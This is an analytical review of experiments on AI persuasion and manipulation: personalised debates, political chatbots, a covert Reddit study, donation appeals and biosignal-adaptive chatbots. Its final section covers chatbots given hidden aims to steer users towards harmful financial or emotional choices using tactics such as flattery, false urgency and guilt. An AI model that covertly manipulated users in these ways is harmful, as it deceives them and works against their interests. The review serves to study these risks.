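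If the six facts did help, it is also unclear how GPT-4 used them. Salvi and colleagues compared the language of the debates and found that GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with or without the facts. It relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge, whereas human debaters told more stories and made more appeals to similarity, trust and support. The facts may have affected which arguments GPT-4 picked but not its tone. Nothing in this analysis suggests that it won by playing on people's feelings.

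Two other features of the debates complicate the result. People tended to move further towards the side they had argued, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with the demographic facts. Giving GPT-4 those facts may therefore have worked partly by counteracting the effect of arguing a case for ten minutes. Participants also recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times in four, and those who thought they were debating an AI moved closer to their opponent's position. It isn't clear whether they found it easier to give way to an AI or inferred from a good argument that their opponent was one. Adjusting for these beliefs changed the main result very little.

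### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

A much larger study found that personalisation makes chatbots more persuasive, but only slightly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. *Science* published the study in December 2025, as the UK AI Security Institute announced in *How do AI models persuade?*, but the figures below are from the preprint.

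Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers personalised the chatbots in three ways:

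- They added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the chatbot's instructions.
- They trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This included the rating and explanation along with nine other facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how important the issue was to the person.
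- They used a separate scoring model to choose the most persuasive of 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn. In the personalised version, the scoring model had the same information about the participant.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points across all three methods, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This is less than a twentieth of the average shift. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The sample was large enough for the researchers to be fairly sure that the effect was both real and small.

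Other changes had larger effects. Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Using the scoring model added 2.32 points for open models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, but only about 0.63 for models that companies had already trained extensively. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's training were 3.50 points apart.

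These gains seem to come from the amount of information in a conversation. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Two more psychological strategies were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Moral reframing ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing starts by drawing out the listener's views. This fits poorly with the theory that a chatbot gains influence by understanding the person, at least for political opinions.

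The extra information was often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. But changing a user's mind with 25 confident claims, many of them false, serves that user badly, and the chatbot needed no personal information to do it.

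Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven recent models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Their results on information-based instructions differed from those of Hackenburg and colleagues, so the advantage of information may not hold everywhere. The models also differed widely, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

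One month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect on their opinions remained.

### How both results can be right

The rise of 81.2 per cent and the gain of 0.43 points have different baselines, so they cannot be compared directly. Hackenburg and colleagues found the 0.43-point gain by comparing chatbots that had personal information with chatbots that did not. The equivalent result from the debates is the corrected 48.7 per cent, which is far less precise.

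The outcomes also differ. The figure from the debates is a change in odds on a five-point scale, and the figure from the British experiments is a change in the average on a 100-point scale. Converting both to Cohen's d allows a rough comparison. The interval from the debates corresponds to a d between just below zero and 0.45. The gain of 0.43 points in the British experiments would be a d of about 0.02 if opinions had a standard deviation of about 25 points, a figure assumed here for illustration. That is near the bottom of the interval from the debates but inside it, so the debates included too few people to rule out that the six facts given to GPT-4 had an effect just as small.

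It is also possible that the profile really did help more in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. With so little space, picking the right argument for the listener could matter a great deal. The chatbots in the British experiments had about seven turns and could try several arguments, so they had less need to guess which one would work. The models also differed, and the debates used only GPT-4. Neither team tested these explanations.

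The kind of information matters as well. The six facts given to GPT-4 did not include the participant's opinion on the question. In the first of the British experiments, the personalised chatbot received the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, but no demographic facts. Opinions and reasons ought to be more useful for persuasion, but people also tend to reveal them when they discuss an issue. Suppose Ruth, the companion user imagined earlier, opposes a higher pension age because her brother was still laying bricks at 64. She would probably mention him in her first or second message, so a chatbot without a profile would have the same fact only a minute or two later than a chatbot with one.

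The debates may have given GPT-4 less opportunity to learn in this way. Participants argued the side they were assigned, so what they typed was a poor guide to their own beliefs, and a survey could supply information that the conversation did not.

The 0.43 points therefore measure only what a profile adds to what the conversation already reveals. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a fixed 200-word message. Talking to GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than reading its message. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. Some of this advantage may come from adapting to the person, but a conversation also takes longer and has room for more facts, so the comparison cannot show how much adaptation contributes.

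### Traits inferred from Reddit histories

Participants in these experiments were volunteers who knew they were in a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment, approved by the University of Zurich's ethics committee, that was designed to test whether the results would hold among people who did not know. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a symbol called a delta.

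From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted replies written by language models. For some posts, the models received only the post. For others, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a separate model had inferred from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. In both cases, the models wrote 16 drafts and another model chose the best. A third group of posts received replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

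Replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time when they used the inferred traits and 17 per cent of the time when they did not. Replies from the model trained on successful comments earned one 9 per cent of the time. With roughly 160 posts in each group, a simple calculation puts the effect of using the traits anywhere between a decrease of about 7 percentage points and an increase of about 10. The experiment provides no evidence that the traits helped, but it was too small to show that they didn't.

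Even the models without the traits had a post giving the author's opinion and reasons, which are probably more useful in an argument than the author's age. The models with the traits also had five labels taken from the author's posting history, but not the history itself. If the author had written about a divorce or a bereavement, the demographic labels left that out, so the experiment does not test the effect of knowing someone's emotional history.

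The comparison with human commenters is more striking but harder to interpret. Human comments earned a delta 3 per cent of the time, but they came from whoever happened to reply, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers had also excluded posts that required recent knowledge. People award deltas publicly, in a forum where they have invited disagreement, so a delta may sometimes reflect politeness. It also doesn't show that the person still held the new opinion a week later.

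The results are preliminary and come from an extended abstract written while the experiment was still running. The researchers had replied to 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. The abstract does not break down the deletions by type of reply. If some kinds of reply made authors more likely to delete their posts, the success rates would be misleading.

The ethical problem is that the forum's members had not agreed to take part. They did not know that AI was writing the replies, or that a model had inferred the ethnicity and politics of some of them from what they had written elsewhere. As precautions, one of the researchers reviewed every comment for harmful content before it was posted, and the team planned to inform the forum after the experiment. But telling people afterwards doesn't give them the chance to refuse. A defender could reply that the secrecy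 made the experiment realistic, and that companies or governments could do the same without telling anyone. This is a reason to want the evidence, but it doesn't justify collecting it from the forum's members without asking them. The researchers present the experiment as a warning about covert AI accounts, and note that no one in the forum raised suspicions about theirs.

### AI against expert persuaders

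Chatbots can also be highly persuasive when researchers don't try to personalise them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash bonuses of £1,000. Everyone communicated by text, and participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI.

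The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts. Professional canvassers, for example, shifted opinions on British policy questions by 6.9 percentage points compared with a control group, and the AI systems shifted them by a further 5.9 points. The amount of information again seems to explain much of the difference. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and message length to match the debaters', it made about 12, and coached debaters could then equal it.

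The AI systems appear to have had no data on participants beyond what the participants typed. The researchers say they instructed the systems to provide information, but don't mention giving them profiles. They recorded each participant's initial opinion, and in the donation experiment also their age and ideology, but describe using these only in the statistical analysis. The systems' advantage over experts therefore suggests that a chatbot can outperform skilled humans without a profile of the person it is talking to. It isn't evidence for personalisation, because the researchers didn't vary the information the systems had about participants.

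The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a fundraising company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the figures first published, people who talked to canvassers gave an average of 6.4 pence more than a control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more. In a revised version of the paper from November 2026, the researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. Participants gave away real money, but giving up part of an unexpected £1 is a small sacrifice.

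The researchers had told Claude to use only one strategy, explaining what a donation would achieve. But participants also rated Claude above the canvassers for stirring their emotions, making them anticipate regret and getting them to commit step by step. These methods are closer to emotional manipulation than listing facts is. However, participants rated Claude higher on every item, including empathy and enjoyment of the conversation, so they may simply have preferred it overall. The ratings also don't show whether Claude undermined their judgement or gave them good reasons to care about the charity.

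The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from someone a person already has a relationship with can be unusually effective, and that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people know and trust. Users of a companion app may know and trust the chatbot itself, and experiments with strangers don't measure any influence this gives it.

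The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, about four to ten months after most of the conversations. The effects on opinion had faded substantially, whether the persuader was human or AI. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 bonus, those who had talked to Claude months earlier no longer gave detectably more. Most participants had discussed a given issue only once, and the researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow.

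## Donation and advertising experiments: single traits, false profiles and bodily signals

The political experiments gave chatbots up to eleven facts about each participant, but these facts helped little. Advertisers and fundraisers often use fewer facts, sometimes a single trait, and they can measure purchases and donations as well as opinions. Most experiments in this field use a fixed message, such as an advert or a social media post, so the writer knows nothing about the recipient beyond the profile.

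### Targeting from a single Facebook Like

In 2017, Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by the pages people had "liked", but not by personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, used Likes to target people by personality indirectly. The myPersonality database held the Likes of millions of users and their answers to a 100-question personality test. The researchers used it to work out the average personality of the people who liked each page, then picked ten pages whose fans were especially extraverted and ten whose fans were especially introverted. Liking "Making People Laugh", for example, suggested that someone was extraverted, while liking "Stargate" suggested that they were introverted.

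Their first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The researchers wrote some adverts for extraverts and some for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.13 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women whose advert matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women whose advert didn't. The matched adverts led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 people reached, compared with about 10 for the mismatched ones. Matching made no difference to how many people clicked.

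Stillwell (2017), one of the researchers, presented the study as showing that companies need only one Like to target customers effectively. The advertiser did use only one Like per customer, but that Like was informative only because a great many other people had already supplied both their Likes and their test scores. A company with millions of companion chatbot users could similarly draw a conclusion from one remark because it has seen what other people who made that remark went on to do.

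This campaign also had no neutral advert for comparison. An introvert who saw the extraverts' advert in effect received a message based on a false profile. The matched adverts may have attracted buyers, the mismatched ones may have put them off, or both. The second campaign, for a crossword app, had the same design but used openness to experience, which separates people who like novelty from those who prefer the familiar. Among people low in openness, 0.96 per cent installed the app after a matching advert and 0.41 per cent after a mismatched one. Among people high in openness, the matching advert did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

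Only the third campaign compared a tailored advert with an ordinary one. It promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, whose Likes suggested that they were introverted on average. The company's usual text advertised "intense action", while the researchers wrote "Hard day?" and offered a puzzle to wind down with. The new text raised the odds of installing the game by 15 per cent, with installs rising from 0.32 to 0.37 per cent of people reached. This gain is much smaller than the first campaign's, but it may better indicate how much knowing one trait helps an advertiser who would otherwise run a decent general advert. Better writing may account for some of the gain, although the researchers report further analysis suggesting that it does not explain all of it.

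Critics objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the adverts at random. Its software selects who within an audience sees each advert, and favours people predicted to respond. If it found keener shoppers for the matched adverts, sales would differ even if matching did nothing. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that this could threaten such studies in general, but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. A generally better advert or a generally keener audience could not have produced that pattern, because the introverts' adverts sold better to introverts (121 purchases against 90) and the extraverts' adverts sold better to extraverts (117 against 62).

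The software could still have found a different kind of buyer for each pairing. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain that advertising platforms' own tests mix the effect of an advert's content with the effect of the algorithm's choice of viewers, and that platforms have little incentive to let researchers separate the two effects. Other critics attribute the results to the quality of the adverts. *Correction for Sharp et al., Psychological targeting* (2018) disclosed that one critical letter was written by employees of an institute that receives money from Facebook and its competitors.

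Survey experiments avoid the platform's algorithm, because the researchers decide who sees what. Ben Tappin and colleagues ran one with American political adverts in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They tested the adverts in advance and used machine learning to predict which would work best on which people. In their first study, this beat simpler strategies by an estimated 70 per cent or more, mostly on one of the two policy issues. They found no evidence that targeting by more than one characteristic worked better than targeting by one.

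### True and false profiles in donation appeals

Comparing matched and mismatched messages with a generic one can separate the benefit of a match from the harm of a mismatch. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments that did this, with 658 and 642 American adults. Each participant read six short posts, which appeared to come from six cancer research charities, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People wrote three of the posts, and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one suited the participant's profile and one suited somebody else's. Participants did not know who had written a post or whom it was meant for.

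The profile had four attributes: age group, sex, political leaning (left or right), and whether the person was religious. The false profile reversed them. An older, religious, right-leaning man would get a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. People in the middle age group had no opposite, so the researchers randomly assigned them a post written for either young or older people.

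The experiments differed mainly in their human writers. In the first, 16 students trained in behavioural science wrote for all the groups. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote tailored posts only for people like themselves, with $10 prizes for the ten posts that raised the most. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts.

GPT-4.5's posts raised more money than human posts in both experiments. On average, each received 14.2 per cent of the 10-cent bonus in the first experiment, compared with 12.7 per cent for human posts, and 13.3 per cent compared with 10.5 per cent in the second. The differences were less than a third of a cent per post. The model used more positive and more moral language than the human writers, but the researchers did not test whether this explained the higher donations.

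A true profile did not increase donations over a generic post in the first experiment. In the second it did:

| Second experiment | Generic | True profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the bonus per post, all authors | 11.1 per cent | 13.7 per cent | 11.0 per cent |
| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts, from 1 to 7 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of human posts, from 1 to 7 | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |

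Caffier and colleagues attribute the gain to the human writers, who were now addressing people like themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gain did not differ significantly between human and model posts, and the model's posts had not changed since the first experiment. Chance may account for some of the difference between the two results.

The researchers also conclude that false profiles consistently did worse than generic posts. The ratings of GPT-4.5's posts support this in both experiments, and participants were also less likely to "like" its mismatched posts. The evidence from donations is much weaker. In the second experiment, falsely personalised posts raised almost exactly as much as generic ones. In the first, the researchers report an overall penalty for false profiles, but the difference was not significant for either the human posts or the model's when analysed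 separately. The donations show more clearly that true profiles did better than false ones. Among people who donated, the share of their donations going to posts with a true profile was 3.8 percentage points higher than the share going to posts with a false one in the first experiment, and 8.3 points higher in the second.

Human writers' posts showed no such penalty in the ratings. The writers may have relied less on the profile, so a post meant for someone else still read like a general appeal. A model that follows its instructions closely could make the intended reader obvious. Caffier and colleagues suggest that such a message seems less relevant to other readers than one addressed to nobody in particular.

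Participants also saw all six posts on one page, which made a mismatch easy to notice, and they donated money the researchers had given them a few minutes earlier.

### What a wrong guess costs

A commercial system usually has to infer its user's traits, and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that a correct profile improves the result by g compared with a generic message, that an incorrect one worsens it by l, and that the system is right with probability q. The expected change from personalising is

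qg − (1 − q)l,

which is positive only when q is greater than l / (g + l).

For donations in the second experiment, g was 2.6 percentage points and l was 0.1, so personalising would be worthwhile even if the system were right only 4 per cent of the time. For the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts, g was about zero and l was 0.39, so no level of accuracy would make it worthwhile. Whether personalising is worthwhile therefore depends on which outcome is measured, even within one experiment. Both calculations are imprecise, because small errors in g and l change the answer a great deal. The false profiles in these experiments were also wrong about nearly everything. A real system would often get the age and sex right and the religion wrong, and such partial errors would probably lower donations or persuasiveness by less.

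The two models that Jain and colleagues tested misjudged many students' politics even after two weeks of conversation. If wrong guesses put people off as much as the ratings suggest, a system that inaccurate might do better to keep its messages general until the user states the relevant fact.

Unlike a post, a chatbot can also recover from a mistake. If Ruth's companion assumes that she is religious and offers to pray for her brother, she can tell it that she doesn't believe in God. The reply was awkward, but the chatbot now has a true fact about her. If the app saves the wrong inference and not the correction, though, the chatbot may make the same offer on the anniversary of his death. A mistake about a bereavement would probably hurt more than a poorly targeted charity appeal, and it would also show Ruth that the system had been guessing about her.

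None of this protects people whom the system assesses correctly. A company that judges a feature by its average results could keep it even if it alienated some users, as long as enough others stayed.

### Personality-matched adverts and general techniques

Language models can now write the adverts that Matz's team had to write by hand. One study in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* tested AI-generated iPhone adverts, each aimed at a particular trait. More extraverted people rated the extraverts' advert as more effective and were willing to pay more for the phone, about $33 for each standard deviation of extraversion. For openness the figure was $19, but the interval included zero. These results show that people's traits predict how they react to a tailored advert, but not how much better that advert is than a good general one.

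Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, compared adverts by language models with adverts by human experts. The first of their two experiments had 400 participants and used adverts matched to openness or to neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress. Of the traits in these studies, neuroticism is the closest to an emotional weakness that someone could exploit. When participants saw a model's advert and a human's side by side, they preferred the model's 51.1 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split.

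The second experiment, with 800 participants, replaced personality targeting with four techniques meant to work on anyone. Authority invokes an expert, consensus points to what other people do, and scarcity warns that an offer may run out. The fourth, which the researchers call cognition, relates to how easily people process a message. This time participants preferred the model's adverts 59.1 per cent of the time. The share was highest for authority, at 63.0 per cent, and consensus, at 62.5 per cent.

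These results show that a model can be better than human experts at writing adverts with no information about the reader, although participants only stated a preference between adverts and did not have to buy anything. The experiments compared the model with human experts and never compared general techniques with personality matching, so the figures don't show which works better. A model could be no better than an expert at personality matching because both were excellent at it or because both were poor. The second experiment also added pictures, and the researchers attribute some of the model's success to how well its pictures and text fitted together.

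### A chatbot that adapts to heart rate and pupil size

A person's pulse, unlike their personality scores, can change from one message to the next. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could use such changes. They recruited 24 participants through a university in Australia and had them wear a virtual reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each participant picked four of their own opinions and discussed each one aloud for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite side in replies of at most two sentences.

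In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received a summary of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied while they heard and answered its last message, along with their resting averages. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone to suit it and not mention the signals. In the other two conversations, it received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout. They did not learn until after the second conversation that the chatbot could use their bodily signals, so one of the first two conversations used the signals without their knowledge, and the other did not use them.

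Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (95 per cent interval 0.66 to 2.17). The difference in opinion change was smaller. Across all four conversations, people shifted 0.57 of a point further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

The differences in perceived persuasiveness and in opinions cover different conversations, which exaggerates the gap between them. Once participants knew about the sensing, the advantage in perceived persuasiveness fell to 0.33 of a point, so it averaged about 0.9 over all four conversations, still more than the 0.57 for opinions. Some participants explained in interviews that the chatbot had made good points but they were already committed to their view. Opinions did not change in 44 of the 93 conversations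 that the researchers could score. They moved towards the chatbot in 25 of the 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of the 46 without.

Other research also finds that people's ratings of how persuasive a message is are only moderately related to its actual influence. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes or intentions. In the two donation experiments, the correlations between a post's persuasiveness rating and the money it received were 0.34 and 0.38. Ratings are therefore some evidence of influence, but studies that report only ratings could mislead readers about how much people would change their minds or spend.

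The effect could have come from the bodily signals or from the extra instructions given to the chatbot that received them. In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues separated the two and asked four researchers to judge the replies. The judges recognised adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and the instructions, in 38 when it had only the instructions, and in 7 when it had only the signals. The signals therefore affected what the model wrote when it was told to use them. But the test did not measure whether these replies persuaded anyone, or whether the model had read the person's emotions correctly. A racing heart can accompany anger, interest or the effort of thinking of an answer within the 50-second limit.

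The change in style could also explain the result. On average, 68 per cent of the chatbot's replies in a conversation contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92 per cent when it did not. It argued more by assertion with the signals, and people may have found that more convincing. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot another person's pulse, as a bodily version of a false profile. If the chatbot were equally persuasive, it would not have been gaining anything from reading the individual.

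Even without that test, the experiment is worth taking seriously because participants could not tell when the chatbot was using the signals. One said they couldn't work out what it was doing with the data even after being informed. People also don't choose to disclose their heart rate. Ruth can avoid mentioning her brother, but she can't keep her pulse steady at will when the companion mentions him. However, the experiment had 24 participants and used different topics in each condition, so a larger study is needed before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

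### Emotional style, and what carries over to conversation

A chatbot can also change how emotional it sounds without adapting to the user. Wei and colleagues summarise two studies in which Hüseyin Uğur Genç and co-authors had people talk to chatbots about giving to charity. *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (2025) varied the chatbot's emotional language, and *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) varied the personality expressed in its wording. These changes affected trust and empathy, but donations did not consistently change.

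This counts against the idea that a warmer or more emotional style automatically gives a chatbot control over what people do with their money. It is less reassuring about AI companions, because a companion company may profit directly from trust if people who feel understood come back, whereas trust is useful to a charity only if it leads to donations.

Another donation study, a 2024 preprint by White and others, seems more favourable to personalisation. According to Caffier and colleagues, it found that personalised conversations with a chatbot led to higher donations. But the comparison group had a non-personalised conversation about an unrelated topic, so people may have given more because they had just discussed charity, rather than because the conversation was personalised.

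The experiments with fixed messages are most useful for chatbot research as a guide to choosing a baseline. Matched adverts appear much more effective when compared with mismatched adverts than when compared with ordinary ones, and there is no reason to expect chatbots to differ. An experiment that compares a chatbot given a true profile with one given a false profile will therefore tend to overstate what the true profile adds. The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over to conversation. People can reveal relevant facts themselves as they talk, which should make a profile less valuable, but the chatbot also has many chances to use the profile, which could make it more valuable.

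Bodily signals may be an exception to the first of these, since people rarely tell a chatbot how fast their heart is beating. What the chatbot could do with these signals over a longer period is unknown, because Wei's participants spent about half an hour with it in total and it had no record of each person's reactions from earlier days.

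## Experiments in which the chatbot hides its aim

People generally know what an advert or a charity appeal is for. Someone who asks a chatbot which fitness tracker to buy, or how to deal with a friend who has hurt them, expects an answer that serves their own interests. If the chatbot's operator has given it a different aim, the user has little reason to be on guard. Four recent experiments tested chatbots with hidden aims on real people. In three, the aim was to change people's beliefs or choices, and in the fourth it was to collect personal information.

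### Choices with harmful options built in

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 adults to either financial or emotional decisions. In each of three scenarios, participants read an imaginary user's request for advice, written by the researchers, and rated four possible answers on a ten-point scale. They then discussed the answers for at least ten turns with a chatbot running on GPT-4o and rated them again.

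One option always suited the imaginary user best, and the other three were harmful in different ways. The financial scenarios involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. One harmful option resembled a scam, with a low price, few or no reviews and only pre-orders available. Another went over the user's budget for features they didn't need. The third was cheap at first but came with a subscription that would eventually cost more than the user could afford.

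The emotional scenarios dealt with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The best option was to take practical steps and turn to supportive people. The harmful options were withdrawing, venting without reflecting, and blaming oneself.

Participants talked to one of three versions of the chatbot. The neutral version had instructions to give unbiased help. The second had a hidden aim of steering the participant towards one harmful option. Its instructions described a scheme that gave 100 points if the participant ended up preferring that option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the best. The third version had the same aim and points scheme, along with a list of eleven psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

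| Share of decisions | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3 per cent | 61.4 per cent | 59.6 per cent |
| Financial: moved towards the best option | 31.7 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 4.4 per cent |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8 per cent | 42.3 per cent | 41.5 per cent |
| Emotional: moved towards the best option | 28.2 per cent | 11.7 per cent | 13.0 per cent |

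The abstract gives different figures for two of the financial results, 62.3 per cent for the hidden aim and 35.8 per cent for the neutral chatbot. The figures above are probably correct, because they appear in both the results section and the supplementary table, where the categories add up to 100 per cent.

Moves to a harmful option include switches from one harmful option to another, so some of the people in that row had never preferred the best option. The final choices are easier to interpret. Totals calculated from the categories in the supplementary table show that the best option finished top, alone or tied, in about 66 per cent of emotional decisions with the neutral chatbot and 37 per cent with the one that had a hidden aim. In financial decisions, the figures were about 48 and 15 per cent.

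Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were more susceptible to manipulation in financial decisions, perhaps because they see AI as objective about numbers. But even with the neutral chatbot, people moved to harmful options more often in the financial scenarios, which may have been harder. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the chatbot with a hidden aim raised the rate of harmful moves by 33 percentage points in financial decisions and by 30 in emotional ones. Both effects had a Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between percentages, of 0.68. The emotional effect is large but imprecise. A simple calculation puts it at about 19 to 40 points, and the true range is wider because each person made three decisions.

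Part of the harm was that people missed the advice a neutral chatbot would have given them. In the emotional scenarios, the average rating of the best option rose from 7.22 to 8.25 with the neutral chatbot. With the hidden aim, it barely changed, going from 6.88 to 6.71, while the rating of the option that the chatbot was secretly promoting rose from 5.75 to 7.19. A user in that position would come away with a higher opinion of a bad option and wouldn't feel that they had been talked out of anything.

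Most participants found even the chatbots with hidden aims helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86 per cent of those who talked to the version with a hidden aim and no list of tactics described it as helpful, compared with 87 per cent for the neutral version. Few mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but the researchers did not ask about this directly, so some people may have had suspicions they did not write down.

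Participants made hypothetical choices on behalf of somebody else. People may recommend withdrawal to an imaginary stranger more readily than they would withdraw from a real friend. They may also resist less when nothing is at stake, and check the reviews before spending their own money. The researchers reasonably excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness to avoid distressing them. Such people can still use companion apps, and the experiment does not estimate how they would respond.

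### Small stakes in three countries

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, let participants act on their decisions with their own pay. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people. Their nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

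Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards that favoured one side. Gemini had secret instructions to argue for one side, for example to support or oppose police use of live facial recognition, or to promote the riskier of two investment funds. One version of the instructions also included using manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other included only the hidden aim and a rule against deceiving the participant or inventing information.

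Participants could then act on their views. After the policy discussions, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, which was $3 in the United States. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake another small bonus on their investment plan. In the health experiments, which compared two food supplements, they could ask for a consultation and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only afterwards.

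The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts. People who "changed sides" began on the opposite side from the cards or the model and crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, hidden aim only | Gemini, told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 per cent | 46 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Policy: donated | 12 per cent | 15 per cent | 15 per cent |
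| Finance: changed sides | 35 per cent | 62 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Finance: staked a bonus | 52 per cent | 60 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Health: changed sides | 46 per cent | 41 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 11 per cent |

Gemini changed many more minds about investments than the cards did, and somewhat more about policy. Its effect on behaviour was weaker. Gemini clearly outperformed the cards in only two of the six tests of behaviour (two for each subject), which were signing petitions and staking the bonus. The increase in donations was too small to distinguish from chance, and neither version of Gemini made people noticeably more likely to seek advice or pay for a supplement.

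The health results were the weakest overall. When people already leaned towards the supplement Gemini was promoting, the version with only a hidden aim strengthened that preference less than the cards did. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, which the researchers think may reflect its safety training. The cards were also unusually persuasive here, perhaps because they presented their claims as reviews from focus groups.

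These comparisons don't isolate the effect of hiding an aim, because no group talked to an honest chatbot. Talking to Gemini exposed people to both a conversation and a hidden aim, and Hackenburg and colleagues had found that a conversation can persuade more than a fixed message. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues is smaller but has the better control group, because its neutral chatbot also held a conversation.

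The outcomes also don't show that anyone came to harm. Gemini argued for the safer fund with some participants and the riskier one with others, and neither choice was wrong. Staking a bonus that might double or halve could be a sensible gamble. Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to good arguments as well as to manipulation.

The researchers found large differences between countries, mostly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action on policy or health, although their existing beliefs on these subjects strengthened less often. But the analysis combined results from the different conditions, so it compares how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much the chatbot contributed. The policy questions also differed by country. The results are a good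 reason not to assume that findings from Britain or America apply elsewhere, but they don't establish that people in one country are easier to manipulate.

### Whether manipulative tactics make the difference

The list of eleven tactics made almost no difference in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. Rates of harmful moves with and without it differed by no more than two percentage points. The researchers suggest that the tactics helped in the financial scenarios because ratings moved slightly further there, but a direct comparison of the two versions showed no significant difference. In the emotional scenarios, the version with the list did slightly worse.

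The finding shows that a model with a hidden aim and a prompt to think about the user's weak points doesn't need a list of tactics. It doesn't show that tactics are useless. GPT-4o has learned from a vast amount of human writing, which includes plenty of salesmanship and guilt, and the version without the list was free to use any of it. The researchers classified the tactics only in the replies of the version that had the list, so nobody knows how different the two were. The version without the list was also told to reason about the participant's beliefs, desires and emotions, and about the weaknesses associated with their personality, before choosing what to say.

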